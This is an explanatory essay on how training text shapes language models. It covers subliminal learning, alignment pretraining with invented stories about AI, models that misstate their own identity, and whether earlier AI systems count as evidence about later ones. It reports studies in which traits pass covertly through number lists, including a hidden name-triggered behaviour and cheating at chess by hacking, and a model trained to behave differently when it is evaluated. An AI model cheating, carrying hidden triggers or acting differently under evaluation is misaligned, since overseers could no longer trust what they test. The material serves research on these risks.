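In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A teacher model's preference for wolves slightly changes which numbers it writes, through connections inside the network that are unrelated to meaning. A student model can pick up the preference from those numbers only if it has the same connections, and two networks usually share them only if they started out very similar.

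In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student model must share for a bias to transfer. They used small base models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. They counted a transfer when the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than did any comparison student trained by an unbiased teacher.

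| What teacher and student share | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much weaker without one. Transfer between different models may be easier through ordinary prose than through numbers, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

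Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. In one family of models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer. Much of the signal there was just a preference for certain numbers. In another family, the random lists produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but in a much smaller base model. Transfer also depended on the instructions before the conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time had the same opening instruction, which named it as Qwen,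 in training and in the test. Without that instruction in the test, it mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time.

More serious traits can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) describes a teacher trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The transfer was always incomplete, and in some experiments the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone.

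A Bayesian reader would take the numbers as evidence that whoever wrote them loves wolves, without changing its own favourite animal. The student acquires the preference because it learns to write the numbers itself, and it uses the same weights to answer the question about animals. The training doesn't distinguish "whoever wrote these lists loves wolves" from "I love wolves". This fits the trait's dependence on the opening instruction, since the student seems to learn how a particular character writes and shows the trait mainly when it is playing that character again.

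### Stories about how AI systems behave

Subliminal learning gives a model a trait through text that never mentions it. Text that openly describes AI systems can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. For two of them, the researchers added made-up documents generated by other language models, which formed about 1% of the training text. These documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, described AI systems in difficult situations.

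In the test, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, and the model chose between two actions. In one question, the task was to design its successor, either with the goals in the official specification or with a secret loyalty to the model's own values. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
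|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action half the time. The 45% and 51% are close to that, so they may partly reflect indifference or confusion about the questions. The stories of bad behaviour also made no difference on questions they didn't cover. So the evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm, although removing the ordinary discussion of AI did lower the harmful share on both sets.

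Adding good examples also worked much better than removing the discussion. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the invented documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and decides against it, while the model trained on the filtered text had read almost nothing about such situations. A model can evidently know about misbehaviour and still avoid it.

The difference survived post-training. After supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good behaviour. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour the model already represents clearly. When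 Tice and colleagues added such stories only late in training, however, some of the harm lasted. Adding good examples only in the final 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

The models were small and answered questions rather than acting. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and did not use reinforcement learning. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow training.

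Documents can also teach a model a specific habit. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron model on documents in which it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. This description was false before the training, but training on the documents led the model to add type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

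### Models that give the wrong name

Text written by earlier models may lead a new model to misstate its own name and maker. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. The most likely reason is that its training text contained many of ChatGPT's answers, either collected from the web or copied deliberately.

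Suppose that 90% of the assistants that name their maker in a model's training text say it is OpenAI. A model that predicts this text well will then answer "OpenAI" nine times out of ten when asked who made it. That answer accurately reflects the text, but it is false for any model made by another company. Familiarity with a few well-known systems may also explain why the models that Bai and colleagues tested attributed almost every longer text to a GPT or Claude model.

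Models also confuse themselves with human authors. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both statements would be ordinary in text written by people.

Developers can correct a wrong name by stating the right one. The default instruction for the Qwen model in the wolf experiment gives both its name and its maker, Alibaba Cloud. A mistaken idea of how the model behaves is harder to correct, because there may be no settled fact to state.

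### Are earlier machines evidence about the next one?

There is a good argument that a model should learn about itself from earlier models, because it resembles them in design, training text and training methods and may have no other evidence about its own abilities. For example, a model needs an estimate of its error rate to judge how far to trust its own multiplications. The mistakes of earlier models provide a much better estimate than textbooks, which contain hardly any mistakes. The estimate should count for more when the models are more closely related, and subliminal learning suggests that closely related models can share even arbitrary traits.

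The main practical objection is that published accounts of AI systems are a poor sample of what those systems do. Much of the material is fiction or speculation, and people seldom write about uneventful conversations. Suppose that an AI system misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000 and somebody always writes about it, while people write about one ordinary conversation in 100,000. Then 91% of the accounts will describe misbehaviour. A model that treated these accounts as typical would overestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of about 9,000.

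A better sample would not solve a deeper problem, which is that a model's future conduct depends partly on what the model predicts. The location of the prize in the box game and the product of two numbers, by contrast, are fixed before anyone answers. If a model does whatever it predicts AI systems will do, one that predicts cheating in 5% of cases will cheat in 5%, and one that predicts it in 45% will cheat in 45%. Both predictions come true, so neither model will find evidence against its own. A model that learns only from its own output will likewise keep whatever figure it started with.

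Even accurate statistics about earlier machines don't show how a model should act. A new accountant who learns that several predecessors stole money has a reason to expect temptation and weak controls, but not a reason to steal. People make this distinction easily because they have aims of their own. A base model asked to continue the accountant's story only predicts what probably comes next.

It therefore seems right for a model to use earlier machines as evidence about its limitations, but wrong to use them as evidence about its name or as a standard of conduct. Developers partly decide how a model behaves when they choose its training text, but text that improves conduct can be poor evidence about the world. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, some of the documents that improved behaviour were written as news reports and research papers about events that never happened. A model that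 learns good conduct from them may also come to believe that the events happened, and may then trust other AI systems more than their real record justifies.
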